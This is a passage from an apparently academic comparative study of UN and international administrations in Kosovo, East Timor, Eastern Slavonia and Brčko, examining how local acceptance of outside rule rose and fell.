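On 16 March 2004 three Albanian children drowned in the river Ibar. A boy who survived said Serbs with a dog had chased them, though UNMIK's investigators later found too little evidence to proceed. On 17 March a peaceful protest in the divided town of Mitrovica turned violent, and for two days crowds of Albanians attacked Serbs and Ashkali, a smaller minority, across Kosovo. Nineteen people died, eleven Albanians and eight Serbs, and more than 900 were injured. Rioters destroyed 30 Serbian Orthodox churches and 610 houses.

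UNMIK was also a target. According to Lemay-Hébert, about 18,000 people had demonstrated on 16 March against its police for arresting former guerrillas, and during the riots crowds burned UN flags and wrecked more than 100 UN vehicles. He argues that calling the violence purely ethnic hides a conflict between the majority and its government. But the crowds also burned down their neighbours' houses, which anger at UNMIK alone doesn't explain.

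The riots did not cause UNMIK's low ratings. The pollsters had finished their interviews about a week earlier, and the next figure in the series, a year later, is five points higher. But the riots did damage UNMIK's claim to keep order. In July 2004, 73.5% of Albanians and 58.4% of Serbs held UNMIK responsible for the crisis, probably for different reasons. Serbs had little confidence left in it by then. Even before the riots, the share of Serbs satisfied with UNMIK's police had fallen from 22.9% to 3.7% over sixteen months.

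The violence also changed policy. UNMIK sped up the transfer of powers. After two reviews by the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide, the UN accepted that talks on status should begin even though Kosovo had met the standards only unevenly. Some Albanians may have concluded that rioting had achieved more than compliance, and Serbs had reason to fear that Albanians would draw this conclusion.

### A popular envoy and an unpopular mission

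Søren Jessen-Petersen, a Dane who knew the region well, became Special Representative in June 2004. Within a year, approval of the office rose from 32.4% to 81.2%. The table also lists 81.2% for the elected government that month, which could be a copying error, but Lemay-Hébert also puts Jessen-Petersen's approval above 80% in 2005.

Better results can't account for this, because the economy grew by 0.3% in 2005 and the number of job-seekers passed 300,000. But Jessen-Petersen handed over powers faster than his predecessor, Harri Holkeri, and made it clear that UNMIK was preparing to leave. This is the best evidence in the series that control over one's own government matters separately from its performance, though it is not clean evidence, because he was also more likeable than Holkeri and showed more sympathy for Albanians.

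UNMIK itself gained only five points that year and another five by September 2005. As in the Saar, people could warm to an official without warming to the institution that sent him. The approval he had won did not last after he left in 2006.

### The protest of February 2007

On 2 February 2007 the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari presented a plan for independence under international supervision, with strong protection for Serbs. Security Council Report (2007) records that 10,000 Serbs demonstrated against the plan in Mitrovica on 9 February. The next day Albanian members and followers of Vetëvendosje ("self-determination"), a movement led by Albin Kurti, marched in Pristina because the plan fell short of full independence. Police fired tear gas and rubber bullets, and two men died. According to WordDisk's *10 February 2007 protest in Kosovo*, they were Arben Xheladini and Mon Balaj, and the officers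 who fired were Romanians serving in UNMIK. Kosovo's interior minister and UNMIK's police commissioner both resigned.

UNMIK's ratings show no clear drop after the deaths. Its rating was 28.0% before them and 31.5% four months afterwards, though the redesigned question could hide a small drop. Most Albanians did not share the marchers' view of the plan. The United Nations (2007) report to the Security Council describes the plan as generally well received by Albanian leaders and the public. The combined figures cannot show how Serbs reacted to the deaths. Their quarrel with UNMIK that month was over the plan, which they thought gave Kosovo away.

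### The legitimacy dilemma and the open end

Lemay-Hébert based what he calls the legitimacy dilemma on interviews he conducted in Kosovo in the summer of 2007. When an outside administrator tightens its control, it becomes answerable for everything that goes wrong, and its rule looks more foreign. As its authority weakens, it has to rely more on its formal powers, which makes the problem worse. On this view, direct rule creates the conditions for its own rejection, however honest or able the administrators are.

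His interviewees mostly described a problem of power. Krenar Gashi, an editor, said people hated "absolute control", not the foreigners. Kurti, who had once campaigned against Serbian rule, called Serbia and UNMIK two sides of the same coin. Lulzim Peci, the director of a research institute, described Holkeri's period as colonial and paternalistic, and an UNMIK official called Jessen-Petersen "the man behind the end of the colonial era". These accounts are useful for understanding how politically active people talked after eight years of UNMIK, but they don't show what ordinary respondents had in mind in 2003. Neither Kurti nor Peci was a detached observer, since Kurti was running a campaign against the mission and Peci had worked on UNDP's surveys.

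The timing of UNMIK's loss of support is hard to reconcile with the dilemma. Direct rule was most complete between 1999 and 2001, but UNMIK was still popular in late 2002 and lost most of its support after elected institutions had started work. Lemay-Hébert also says that people resented UNMIK for doing too little, for example by leaving the north to Belgrade. If both action and inaction cause resentment, the dilemma could explain any decline. Two former UNMIK officials, Iain King and Whit Mason, argued the opposite in a 2006 book, saying that the mission failed because it was too timid to change Kosovo's political culture.

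Knoll has a better explanation of why the trouble came after elections. He argues that an interim administration asks people to accept it because it promises to defend the territory's interests and to hand over power. UNMIK broke the first promise in a dispute over 2,500 hectares of pasture on the southern border, which Yugoslavia had ceded to Macedonia in a 2001 agreement. UNMIK at first treated the agreement as irrelevant, then announced that Kosovo must respect it. UNMIK had to answer to both the Security Council and Kosovo, and it gave priority to the Council.

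The second promise gets harder to keep as time passes. Once a territory has an elected assembly, each refusal to hand over another power is less convincing, and local politicians can use the mission's own democratic language against it. In July 2004 the Assembly approved amendments that would have taken over several reserved powers, and UNMIK replied that the Assembly had no authority to conduct such a review. The mission also judged local institutions against benchmarks that it did not apply to itself. Knoll expected the mission's authority to erode while it remained open-ended, and in *An anomalous legitimacy cycle* (2009) he writes that it did. He did not think this was inevitable for every such administration.

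The surveys support Knoll up to 2004. After that, UNMIK's rating stayed between 27.7% and 34.5% for nearly three years while Kosovo's status remained undecided, which looks more like a stable low level than a continuing decline. The rating did not recover when Ahtisaari began the status talks in late 2005. Knoll could answer that the talks had not settled Kosovo's status. In *The Kosovo Status Process and the Prospect of Sovereignty* (2009), he describes extraordinarily slow progress, and Nyiri reports in *Kosovo's Future* that by July 2007 the prime minister was again threatening to declare independence without the UN's agreement. Kosovo did so in February 2008. By that November, the elected government's rating had risen to 55.7% and UNMIK's had fallen to 20.8%.

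The most likely reading combines the explanations. When reconstruction money ran out and the economy stalled, people blamed UNMIK because it controlled the economy and progress toward independence. The rise in Jessen-Petersen's rating shows that giving up control could win approval without any improvement in living standards. People were still not content with poor results under local control, as the elected government's later collapse shows.

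### Complaints against a government with immunity

UNMIK created an Ombudsperson in June 2000 to investigate complaints of human rights violations and abuse of power, including by UNMIK itself. The office could recommend remedies but could not investigate KFOR or take cases to court. Less than two months later, UNMIK gave itself and its staff legal immunity. Marek Nowicki, the Polish lawyer who held the post until 2006, called Kosovo "the black hole of Europe" in legal terms. He said the UN had come to defend human rights and then left people no legal means of claiming them.

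Nowicki criticised UNMIK often and in public. In February 2006 a new regulation took away the Ombudsperson's power to investigate the mission, and UNMIK did not renew Nowicki's mandate, saying that a Kosovar should have the post. UNMIK created a Human Rights Advisory Panel in March 2006 to replace the lost power, but the Special Representative appointed its three members only in January 2007, and they first met that November. In January 2008 UNMIK's lawyers announced that the Ombudsperson had been entitled to hear complaints against the mission all along.

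The Panel was independent but weak. In 2015 it found that UNMIK had violated the right to life of the two men killed in February 2007. In 2016 it found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families who had lived for years in camps contaminated with lead, and it recommended compensation. Its opinions were only advisory, and the UN did not pay the families. Instead it set up a voluntary trust fund for projects in their communities. In the United Nations (2026) report on Kosovo, the Secretary-General appeals "once again" for contributions to the fund.

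Weak review seems to have had little direct effect on UNMIK's popularity. Its rating fell only from 34.5% to 30.5% during the months when it curbed the Ombudsperson, and many other events may also have affected it. Most respondents had probably never filed a complaint. For those who had, the problem was the design of the review system, because UNMIK chose its own reviewers and decided whether to act on their findings.

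### The mission in 2026

UNMIK still exists, eighteen years after it stopped governing most of Kosovo. In 2006–07 it had an authorised strength of 1,680 individual police officers, and it also had 616 international civilian staff, according to United Nations figures. It now monitors human rights and tries to build trust between communities. In the six months to March 2026 it trained mediators, donated a car to a women's shelter and supported a hiking trail between a Serb village and an Albanian one. About 200,000 people from Kosovo were displaced elsewhere in the region, and nearly 70,000 of them still have needs arising from their displacement.

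Kosovo's voters now choose their own governments, and in February 2026 the Assembly elected one led by Kurti, but voters have no say over UNMIK. UN News' *Kosovo mission head warns ‘mistrust’ threatens post-election stability* (2026) reports that the Security Council was considering a strategic review of the mission in April, and Zëri's *Due në OKB* (2026) records that the mission's head was still reporting to the Council in October. Serbia, whose forces left in 1999 to make way for the UN, wants the mission to stay.

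## East Timor under the United Nations, 1999–2002

Unlike Kosovo, East Timor had a settled political future when the UN began to govern it. On 30 August 1999, after 24 years of Indonesian rule, the East Timorese voted overwhelmingly for independence, and the Indonesian government accepted the result. That October the Security Council created the UN Transitional Administration in East Timor (UNTAET) to prepare the territory for the independence its people had chosen. Even so, within six months some East Timorese leaders wanted the UN to leave.

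### A good start in a ruined territory

Jarat Chopra, a British lecturer in international law who joined UNTAET, thought it had advantages that few peace missions get. The Indonesian army had left, a multinational force kept order, and the population openly welcomed the UN. The UN could also negotiate with a single organisation, the National Council of Timorese Resistance (CNRT), an alliance of independence groups led by the former guerrilla leader Xanana Gusmão.

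After the vote, Indonesian troops and allied militias wrecked the territory. A 2000 article by James Traub, republished by Global Policy Forum, describes it as having no street lights or police, and its people as lacking even chairs and cooking pots. The government expected to raise only $16 million that year, mostly from duties on goods that foreigners bought. About sixty lawyers and thirty-five doctors remained. Almost anything a competent administration did would be a visible improvement.

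UN officials tended to conclude that they had nothing to build on, though the World Bank estimated that only 20% to 25% of civil servants had left. The CNRT was already organising village elections and appointing representatives at every level. In 1999 the UN Development Programme warned that the Timorese would not have endless patience with their fourth foreign administration in sixty years. It urged the mission to make itself redundant as soon as possible, but according to Lemay-Hébert the warning was ignored.

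### The administrator and his council

Sergio Vieira de Mello, a Brazilian UN diplomat who had briefly run the mission in Kosovo, arrived on 16 November 1999. Eleven days later he signed UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/1 on the Authority of the Transitional Administration* (1999), which gave him the same sweeping powers that Kosovo's first regulation had given the Special Representative there. He described the job as "benevolent despotism". His main obligation to the inhabitants was to "consult and cooperate closely" with their representatives. The regulation also abolished the death penalty and six Indonesian security laws.

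Vieira de Mello held the consultation in a National Consultative Council, which he created on 2 December. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 1999/2 on the Establishment of a National Consultative Council* (1999) gave it 15 seats. Seven went to the CNRT, three to other political groups and one to the Catholic Church, while Vieira de Mello and three of his staff took the rest. He appointed the members, whereas those of the Saar's Advisory Council had been elected. He also chaired the meetings and made the decision himself if the members could not agree.

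José Ramos-Horta, the independence movement's best-known diplomat, turned down a seat, joking that he had been powerless outside East Timor for long enough. Gusmão later said the members were there "to put our rubber stamp on Sergio's regulations". Peter Galbraith, a senior UNTAET official, gave a similar account, saying the Timorese thought they had little choice because they had been told the money would stop if they refused.

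### How the welcome wore out

Gusmão was already complaining about foreigners "acting like kings of East Timor" three days before Vieira de Mello landed. In March 2000 some CNRT members talked of civil disobedience against "another group of invaders". In May Ramos-Horta asked the UN Secretary-General to replace every district administrator with a local leader by August and to set a date for the UN's departure.

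Poor results explain some of this anger. *Peacekeepers as nation-builders* (2001) traces many of UNTAET's problems to the UN's standard peacekeeping procedures. Headquarters recruited the international staff centrally and did not require them to know the territory. Vieira de Mello admitted that he had arrived with "a bunch of generalists" who had never worked in a government. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman later calculated that only about a tenth of UNTAET's budget reached the Timorese. His *East Timor* (2001) describes a floating four-star hotel moored a few hundred metres from the old Portuguese governor's house.

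But UNTAET also put its own authority ahead of results. Leaked reports from the districts of Ermera and Liquiçá praised the CNRT's work. In Ermera it was distributing food that aid organisations had failed to distribute, and in Liquiçá it was efficient and most people trusted it. Both reports still recommended that UNTAET take over, one on the grounds that UNTAET had to be "seen to be the administrative authority". An outcome-based theory does not support replacing a body that works well with one that has yet to prove itself.

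UNTAET also chose local staff for their education. Villagers had different ideas from UNTAET about who could legitimately hold such posts and, according to the researcher Tanja Hohe, rejected the people it selected. The officials' education gave them formal technocratic authority but little standing with the people they were supposed to administer.

### "The UN's Kingdom of East Timor"

Chopra ran UNTAET's district administration until he resigned on 6 March 2000, four months into a two-year appointment. He told Webb (2000), in *UN losing its way in East Timor*, that senior officials had tried to block a World Bank project meant to give villagers more control over their lives. The project survived, but he ended up without a telephone, computer or desk. In his resignation letter he predicted that without a timetable for transferring power, the mission would "drift", hold an election as a way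 out and leave the Timorese unprepared to govern.

Interviewed for *Selfish bureaucrats ruining East Timor, says ex-UN planner* (Riley, 2000), the former UN planner accused a small group of officials of putting their careers before the territory. He compared Vieira de Mello to a "pre-constitutional king" who had enormous power over East Timor but could not control his own organisation. He developed the comparison that autumn in *Survival*. "The UN's Kingdom of East Timor" argued that UNTAET was preoccupied with control at the expense of involving the local community in government. By his figures, UNTAET had 174 professional staff in the capital, Dili, in January 2000 and 17 in all thirteen districts.

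Chopra had just lost a fight over his own department, so his account of his colleagues' motives calls for some caution. His complaint about centralised power is better supported. Thirteen UN district administrators signed a protest against "autocratic decision-making", and in December the deputy head of UNTAET's political department offered to resign because his superiors treated Timorese institutions as secondary. In *The UN and East Timor*, Chopra (2001) describes his remedy, a thwarted plan to give political authority to district administrators. But those administrators were also UN appointees, and Ramos-Horta wanted them all removed.

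Vieira de Mello replied that it was a shame Chopra had not raised these problems earlier. Chopra said he had, but the officials he was complaining about had intercepted his memos. *Security Council Briefed by Sergio Vieira de Mello* (United Nations, 2000) records the fuller defence of the mission that Vieira de Mello gave in June. He said the UN had never before had sole responsibility for governing a territory and was poorly equipped for it. Budget rules prevented its engineers from repairing buildings that Timorese officials used. The mission had instructions to raise revenue but could not buy a boat to catch smugglers. Qualified Timorese were scarce because Indonesians had held all the management posts, and the need to act quickly conflicted with the need to consult.

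This is a good explanation of why reconstruction was slow. It doesn't explain why the Timorese council could only give advice, a limit Vieira de Mello had by then decided to change.

### From advice to a share of government

At a week-long conference in May 2000, Vieira de Mello offered Timorese leaders two models. Under what he called the technocratic model, UNTAET would keep political control while filling the civil service with Timorese, so that a fully national administration would be ready at independence. Under the political model, Timorese would also run some departments in coalition with the UN, though he warned that they would then have to share UNTAET's role as a "punching bag". The CNRT enthusiastically chose the political model.

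The choice suggests that the leaders wanted political power, not just more jobs for Timorese or a better-prepared civil service. They had a personal interest in the choice, since some of them would become ministers, and nobody consulted the public.

Power then moved in stages, but until independence the administrator kept the last word.

| Start | Institution | Members | Final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
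| December 1999 | National Consultative Council | 11 Timorese, 4 from UNTAET | Administrator |
| July 2000 | Cabinet | 4 Timorese, 4 from UNTAET | Administrator |
| October 2000 | National Council | 36 Timorese, all appointed | Administrator |
| September 2001 | Constituent Assembly and Council of Ministers | 88 elected members; all-Timorese government | Administrator |
| 20 May 2002 | Independent state | President and parliament | Timorese institutions |

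The Timorese ministers took internal administration, infrastructure, economic affairs and social affairs. UNTAET kept finance, justice, police and political affairs, according to its *Regulation on Transitional Cabinet Approved* (2000). After the cabinet's first meeting, on 17 July, the mission announced that Timorese leaders were governing as "equal partners" for the first time in history. But under *Regulation No. 2000/23 on the Establishment of the Cabinet* (2000), Vieira de Mello chaired the cabinet, broke ties and could change its membership at will. Its decisions had no effect until he approved them.

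The National Council was a bigger advance on the body it replaced. UNTAET's *Regulation No. 2000/24 on the Establishment of a National Council* (2000) provided for 33 Timorese members: ten from political groups, thirteen from the districts and ten from churches, women's organisations, farmers, trade unions and other parts of society. The council could propose and amend laws, question ministers and elect its own speaker, and it normally met in public. Lusa's *Vieira de Mello Announces Members of National Council* records that in October he announced an increase to 36 members, with the three new seats going to political groups. Vieira de Mello still chose the members, and according to Carnegie Council, nobody had really explained to villagers how he chose them.

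Timorese leaders continued to complain. In October Gusmão accused the UN of tokenism and said Timorese were giving their consent as observers. In December the four Timorese ministers threatened to resign, calling themselves "caricatures of ministers in a government of a banana republic". One of them said they had no support staff and that foreigners made most of the decisions. A UNTAET spokeswoman called their frustrations legitimate. Lemay-Hébert notes that Timorese leaders also gained from attacking the UN, because doing so spared them responsibility for setbacks. In January 2001, however, Ramos-Horta, by then the cabinet member for foreign affairs, praised "Timorization" before the Security Council (United Nations, *East Timorese Leader Commends UNTAET's 'Timorization' Policy*, 2001).

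The constitution caused another dispute. Vieira de Mello wanted commissions to consult the public before an elected assembly began its work. The National Council feared the commissions would restrict the assembly, and he eventually set them up by directive. Gusmão resigned in the spring of 2001 over how the constitution was being prepared.

### The election and independence

Voters elected the Constituent Assembly on 30 August 2001, two years to the day after the independence vote. According to East Timor Law Journal (2012), 75 members came from a national proportional vote and 13 from the districts. The assembly had ninety days to adopt a constitution, which needed at least 60 votes. Fretilin, a party with deep roots in the resistance, won 55 seats with 57.4% of the vote, according to Surf Wiki's *2001 East Timorese parliamentary election*. This gave it a majority, but it was five votes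 short of being able to pass a constitution alone. PBS NewsHour's *East Timor Election Passes Peacefully* (2001) reports that the UN estimated turnout that day at 93%, and records no violence at any of the 248 polling stations.

In September Vieira de Mello appointed an all-Timorese Council of Ministers under Fretilin's Mari Alkatiri, but he still had to approve its decisions. Before the election he had joked to the National Council that its members would not get rid of him that easily, and a reporter noted that nobody laughed. Gusmão won the presidential election in April 2002 with 82.7% of the vote, and East Timor became independent on 20 May.

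### Did acceptance recover?

If consent depends on where power comes from and who controls it, consent should have recovered as the Timorese gained a real share of government, but no series of surveys shows whether it did. The Asia Foundation's *East Timor National Survey of Voter Knowledge* (2001) was the first nationwide random survey of Timorese political opinion, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Its summary also doesn't report a rating of UNTAET, the UN administration.

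The interviewers questioned 1,558 people in February and March 2001. Three-quarters thought the country was heading in the right direction, and 12% thought it was not. Sixty-three percent of the optimists mentioned the calmer situation or the end of violence, 24% the economy, 11% new leaders and only 7% the coming election. Sixty percent of all respondents rejected the statement that the government did not care much about people like them. Yet 42% said rising prices had forced them to buy fewer basic goods, and 26% said nothing had improved.

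These answers support the outcome-based explanation more than the leaders' speeches do, since people most often gave peace as their reason for optimism. They also suggest that the public was less angry than the politicians. But most of the evidence of East Timor's disillusionment comes from leaders, journalists and UN staff in Dili, and a poll in mid-2000 might have produced quite different results.

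Ordinary people were not indifferent to self-rule, although no respondent defined democracy as elections and 56% compared the government to a parent and the people to its children. Many who could not define democracy still knew very well what was undemocratic. The National Democratic Institute, which ran 14 focus groups that February, noted that a democratic state had been central to the resistance movement's demand for independence.

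Giving the Timorese half the cabinet seats did not restore acceptance of the UN administration, at least among their leaders, and it did not end street clashes. In February 2001 a crowd in Dili stoned Portuguese riot police who had roughed up a taxi driver, and in March a mob in Baucau attacked Jordanian peacekeepers. An input-based theory can account for this because the Timorese ministers lacked the final say. The cabinet's written rules confirm this, so the explanation does not depend only on the ministers' complaints. Lemay-Hébert describes no comparable revolt after the all-Timorese government took office in September 2001, but this is weak evidence that acceptance recovered, because independence was only eight months away and people had less reason to fight an administration that was leaving.

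### The effect of an end date

A known end date for UN rule could have kept the peace even if power-sharing had no effect. Chopra and Ramos-Horta had both demanded a date, and Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador to the UN, wanted it announced publicly so that people could prepare.

The timing doesn't support a simple version of this explanation. By June 2000 Vieira de Mello was predicting elections, and possibly independence, between 30 August and December 2001. The tokenism speech and the ministers' threat to resign came several months later. If an approximate date had been enough, those complaints should have eased. But he also said the final decision depended on meeting targets, and in May 2001 Chesterman reported growing concern that the transition would be neither smooth nor timely. A firm date might have had a stronger effect than a forecast.

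The two explanations are hard to separate because UNTAET announced its forecast departure date and the mixed cabinet within weeks of each other. They also overlap, since setting a date for the UN to leave meant promising to transfer all its power. The agreement that East Timor would become independent probably also mattered because it made disputes with the UN easier to settle. East Timor's leaders argued about how soon they would have a state and who would govern until then, whereas Kosovo's had to argue about whether they would ever have one. The transfer of power in September 2001 settled much of the East Timorese dispute.

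### The crisis of 2006

In 2006, violence killed 37 people and displaced nearly 150,000, according to the East Timor Law and Justice Bulletin's *East Timorese cautiously optimistic* (2009). The new state's security institutions collapsed, and the UN returned to take charge of policing. The 2002 transfer of power had satisfied Timorese leaders, but it left institutions too weak to keep order four years later.

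According to UN News' *East Timor independence in sight, still much work to do*, Vieira de Mello told the Security Council in July 2001 that it was "quite simply wrong" to equate the political transition with an effective administration. Chopra (2002) wrote in *Building State Failure in East Timor* that the UN had "given birth to a failed state". The courts were especially weak. In January 2005 all 22 Timorese judges failed their evaluations after more than four years on probation. UNTAET had tried to give its new courts a monopoly on justice, but chiefs and elders continued to settle disputes in many villages. In a 2003 survey, 86% of respondents thought village justice was cheaper than the courts, and 75% thought it was faster.

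The departments the UN handed over first were not the ones that failed most visibly in 2006, which complicates the view that it left too early. Timorese ministers had run infrastructure and social affairs since July 2000, while UNTAET kept police and justice for another fourteen months. In June 2000, while the UN was still in full control, the Dutch ambassador told the Security Council that, according to Gusmão, the former guerrillas were "almost in a state of revolt". Timorese leaders may have had too little practice running the security services before independence. Or the UN may have kept police and justice because they were the hardest departments to run, in which case they would probably have failed first whoever had been in charge.

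Critics drew opposite conclusions from the crisis. Engel (2007) blames the international community for failing to build sound state institutions and wants donors to reform how they work. Cunliffe (2006), in *East Timor*, thinks outsiders cannot win self-determination for anybody, and that better-designed missions therefore would not help. Both views are hard to test on one country. UN missions continued to assist the government after 2002, elected politicians made their own decisions for four years, and *State-making and the Post-conflict City* (2008) looks for the missing explanation in the role of Dili itself. Longer UN rule would not necessarily have prevented a breakdown, since Kosovo's riots came nearly five years into direct UN administration.

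The elected government's mandate was also weaker than the 2001 turnout suggests. Voters had chosen an assembly to write a constitution, but it became the new state's parliament, and the next parliamentary election was not until 2007. Six months before the 2001 vote, only 5% of people knew that it was for a Constituent Assembly, and 61% thought they would be choosing a president. Later publicity may have corrected this, but voters had no chance to replace their parliament before the 2006 crisis. The UN handed back control of the police in 2009, one district at a time.

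## Eastern Slavonia and Brčko: outside rule with less resistance

The Saar, Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor all left long records of complaint, which is partly why scholars keep returning to them. Cases chosen for that reason can make unelected foreign rule look sufficient to cause discontent, because they leave out places where it met less resistance. The administrations of Eastern Slavonia from 1996 to 1998 and the Brčko District from 1999, both in the former Yugoslavia, have a reputation for having gone well. Because these two were chosen for their success, they can show that strong resistance is avoidable but not how often missions avoid it.

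### The Erdut agreement

Eastern Slavonia is a fertile part of Croatia, across the Danube from Serbia. About 194,000 people lived there in 1991, 45% of them Croats and 35% Serbs (Bandov and Hajduković, 2019, *A Contribution to the Research of a Neglected Past*). Serb forces and the Yugoslav army then took the region and drove out most of the Croats. By the end of 1995 more than 95% of the inhabitants were Serbs, including about 50,000 refugees from elsewhere. Croatia had just recaptured its other Serb-held regions by force and had a plan to attack this one. Diplomats heard rumours that the attack would come on the weekend of 11 and 12 November.

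On 12 November the Croatian government and the local Serb authorities signed the Erdut Agreement. It asked the UN Security Council to govern the region for twelve months, which the Council could extend by up to twelve more if either side requested it. The UN would disarm the region, set up a mixed police force, help refugees return and hold elections. When the Council created the mission in January 1996, it reaffirmed that the region was part of Croatia. Most of the inhabitants disliked this, but they knew which country their region would belong to, while Kosovo's Albanians were still asking that about Kosovo years later.

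The Serb leaders signed under pressure. Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, had withdrawn his support because he feared another wave of refugees, and the leaders could not have held off the Croatian army alone. Milan Milanović, who signed for them, then told local Serbs that the agreement meant UN troops and no Croatian police, customs or other authorities. Some residents may have accepted UN rule because they believed it would keep Croatia out.

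### Who resisted in Eastern Slavonia

The mission, known as UNTAES, was unusually strong. Jacques Paul Klein, a retired American general, commanded its civilian and military staff. The United Nations' *Brief Chronology* puts its strength at 4,849 troops in May 1996, about one soldier for every 27 inhabitants. The troops had tanks and attack helicopters and could call on NATO aircraft. Within a month of the start of disarmament, the local Serb army had removed or surrendered all its heavy weapons, including 93 tanks. By the following February, a buy-back scheme paid for by Croatia had collected more than 15,000 smaller weapons.

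The loudest opposition came from Croatia, which was due to receive the territory. In September 1996 its lower house voted unanimously for UNTAES to leave the following January. The defence minister threatened military action if Croatia did not have the region back by April 1997. United Nations (1996) describes an "orchestrated attack" on the mission in the Croatian media. Hardline Serbs also obstructed the mission, especially in the northern district of Baranja, where local politicians hindered the offices that issued Croatian identity papers.

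Most of the Serb leadership in Eastern Slavonia wanted UN rule to continue, and the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of UNTAES until 15 July 1997* (1996) records their request for the full second year. President Franjo Tuđman of Croatia offered three months, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *UN Transitional Authority*. The Council granted six months, and later another six. Unlike leaders in East Timor, who pressed the UN to leave because independence would follow, the Serbs wanted it to stay because they would come under Croatian rule once it left.

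Local Serbs did resist the terms of their return to Croatia. AIM's *Elections as the Only Choice* (1997) reports that several thousand people took part in daily protests in Vukovar, the main town, in March 1997. They wanted the region to remain a single unit, while Croatia intended to divide it between two counties. On 6 April local Serb bodies held an unofficial referendum. Turnout was 77%, and 99% voted for a single region. Neither Croatia nor the UN recognised the result.

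Within ten days most of the same people voted in the Croatian local elections that UNTAES organised. A new moderate Serb party won majorities in 11 of the 28 municipalities. Klein had helped by redrawing some boundaries so that several Serb villages had their own councils. Belgrade now wanted the local Serbs to vote, and Vreme's *Following Orders From Belgrade* quotes a common view in their parliament: "Up to now we always listened to Belgrade". Their cooperation was therefore partly due to Milošević, and is weak evidence of what they thought of Klein's right to govern.

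### Quiet streets and a silent exodus

UNTAES returned the region to Croatia on schedule in January 1998, without a new war. About 9,000 Serbs and 6,000 Croats had gone back to their original homes across Croatia since the previous April. United Nations (1997) calls the region's economy stagnant apart from farming, which landmines hampered, and estimates the cost of repairing war damage at $1.2 billion. Unemployment was rampant, but only about 80 people had qualified for unemployment benefit and none had received any.

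The police are harder to assess because the sources disagree. Bandov and Hajduković write that every group trusted the new force because it included their own people. The UN report, written while the force was still operating, states that neither the Serbs who remained nor the Croats who planned to return found the police credible. The UN's account is more convincing because it had no reason to understate its own success.

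The same report treats low emigration as evidence of local confidence, since only about 10% of an estimated 130,000 people had chosen to leave Croatia. In March 1999, however, Human Rights Watch reported that fewer than 60,000 remained of the some 127,000 Serbs who had lived in the region when UNTAES arrived. Between 17,000 and 21,000 had returned to homes elsewhere in Croatia, so more than 45,000 others had gone. Many probably left after the UN did, but the UN may also have missed some earlier departures. In October 1996 it had only 39 border monitors, fewer than half the planned number, and families could leave by unofficial crossings. Of the 166 families the monitors had seen leave for Yugoslavia since mid-June, 150 had gone since 1 September, as Croatian hostility to the mission grew.

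Human Rights Watch blamed the departures on Croatia's treatment of its Serbs. They struggled to obtain pensions and citizenship, and courts evicted displaced Serbs from Croat-owned houses while Croats kept Serb-owned ones. Its *World Report 1999* (1999) also cites harassment by ethnic Croats. The departures are therefore poor evidence that Serbs rejected UN rule, and better evidence that many had never accepted the return to Croatian rule that it was preparing. Serbs could leave for Serbia, while most Kosovo Albanians or East Timorese unhappy with the UN could not leave so easily, and people who intend to leave have less reason to riot. Vreme's reporter met residents queuing for Croatian papers who were nearly all sure they would vote but could not say whether they would stay.

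### The Brčko award

Brčko is a river port in north-eastern Bosnia, on both the narrow corridor that joins the two halves of Republika Srpska and the Federation's route north to Croatia. Serb forces captured the town during the war and expelled its Bosniaks and Croats. The negotiators at Dayton could not agree who should have it, so they gave the decision to three arbitrators and left the Serbs in temporary control. In 1997 the tribunal put the area under an international supervisor, the American diplomat Robert Farrand.

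Resistance was fierce at first. In August 1997 a Serb crowd attacked American soldiers and UN police in the town of Brčko. According to the Brčko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999), demonstrators gathered twelve times the following year to intimidate people trying to return, and the police arrested nobody. One Bosniak shopkeeper who came back with his family gave up after attackers threw a grenade into his shop and blew up his car. About 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, mostly in other people's homes, and local politicians urged them to stay. By one official's count, only nine left for the Federation in two years.

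On 5 March 1999 the tribunal reunited the pre-war municipality of Brčko as a self-governing district that formally belonged to both entities but was governed by neither. The presiding arbitrator, Roberts Owen, decided alone. The two arbitrators appointed by the parties did not sign, but the parties had agreed beforehand that his decision, whatever it was, would bind them if the three could not reach a majority. The award came out on the day the High Representative dismissed Nikola Poplašen, so the protests in Republika Srpska that month were partly about Brčko.

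The award gave the supervisor more control over daily life than the High Representative usually exercised through his Bonn powers:

| Field | What the supervisor could do |
|---|---|
| Law | Approve new laws, and decide on proposed reforms himself if the assembly did not act |
| Courts | Appoint the first judges and the prosecutor |
| Police | Approve the choice of police chief, and set the force's structure |
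| Schools | Take the final decision on what children learned |
| Money | Design the tax system, approve the budget and transfer public property to the District |
| Elections | Decide when the first vote took place and how many seats the assembly had |

He could also punish either entity for obstruction. The tribunal kept the power to change its award and warned that it might give the whole District to one entity if the other seriously failed to comply. These powers had no fixed end date. Supervision would last until the Steering Board, which also oversees the High Representative, ended it. The tribunal noted that all parties wanted supervision to continue indefinitely.

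### The best case for results

The District was established in March 2000, under an assembly that Farrand had appointed. A law commission replaced the two entities' conflicting codes with a single set of laws. Judges had to reapply for their posts, and Serbs, Bosniaks and Croats served in one police force. Schools were the hardest to reform. In October 2000 Serb secondary-school pupils demonstrated violently against sharing a building with Bosniaks. The supervisor imposed a common education law the next year, and children from all three groups began to attend the same schools, an arrangement that remained rare elsewhere in Bosnia.

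Thousands of Bosniaks and Croats came home. At the 2013 census the District was about 42% Bosniak, 35% Serb and 21% Croat. In the early 2000s average pay was higher there than in either entity, partly because public salaries were generous. The District also had its own tax system and did not have to pay for an entity government. The longer-run result is respectable but less striking. By 2022 Brčko, whose economy the tribunal had called depressed, ranked fifth among Bosnia's regions on the human development index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

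Brčko supports an outcome-based theory more strongly than any other territory examined here. Its first district election took place only in October 2004, more than four years after the District began. During that time an appointed foreigner could legislate, approve budgets and decide what schools taught. Yet the street violence of 1997 and 2000 died away, and people of all three groups worked in institutions that Serb leaders had tried to prevent. If the lack of an election were enough to make people withdraw their consent, opposition should have grown with his powers.

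A defender of Raz could say that the supervisor helped people act on reasons they already had. Most families wanted their own house back, but no Bosniak family could return until a Serb family moved out, and the Serb family needed its old home in the Federation. An authority that could enforce property rights solved a problem that neither community could solve alone.

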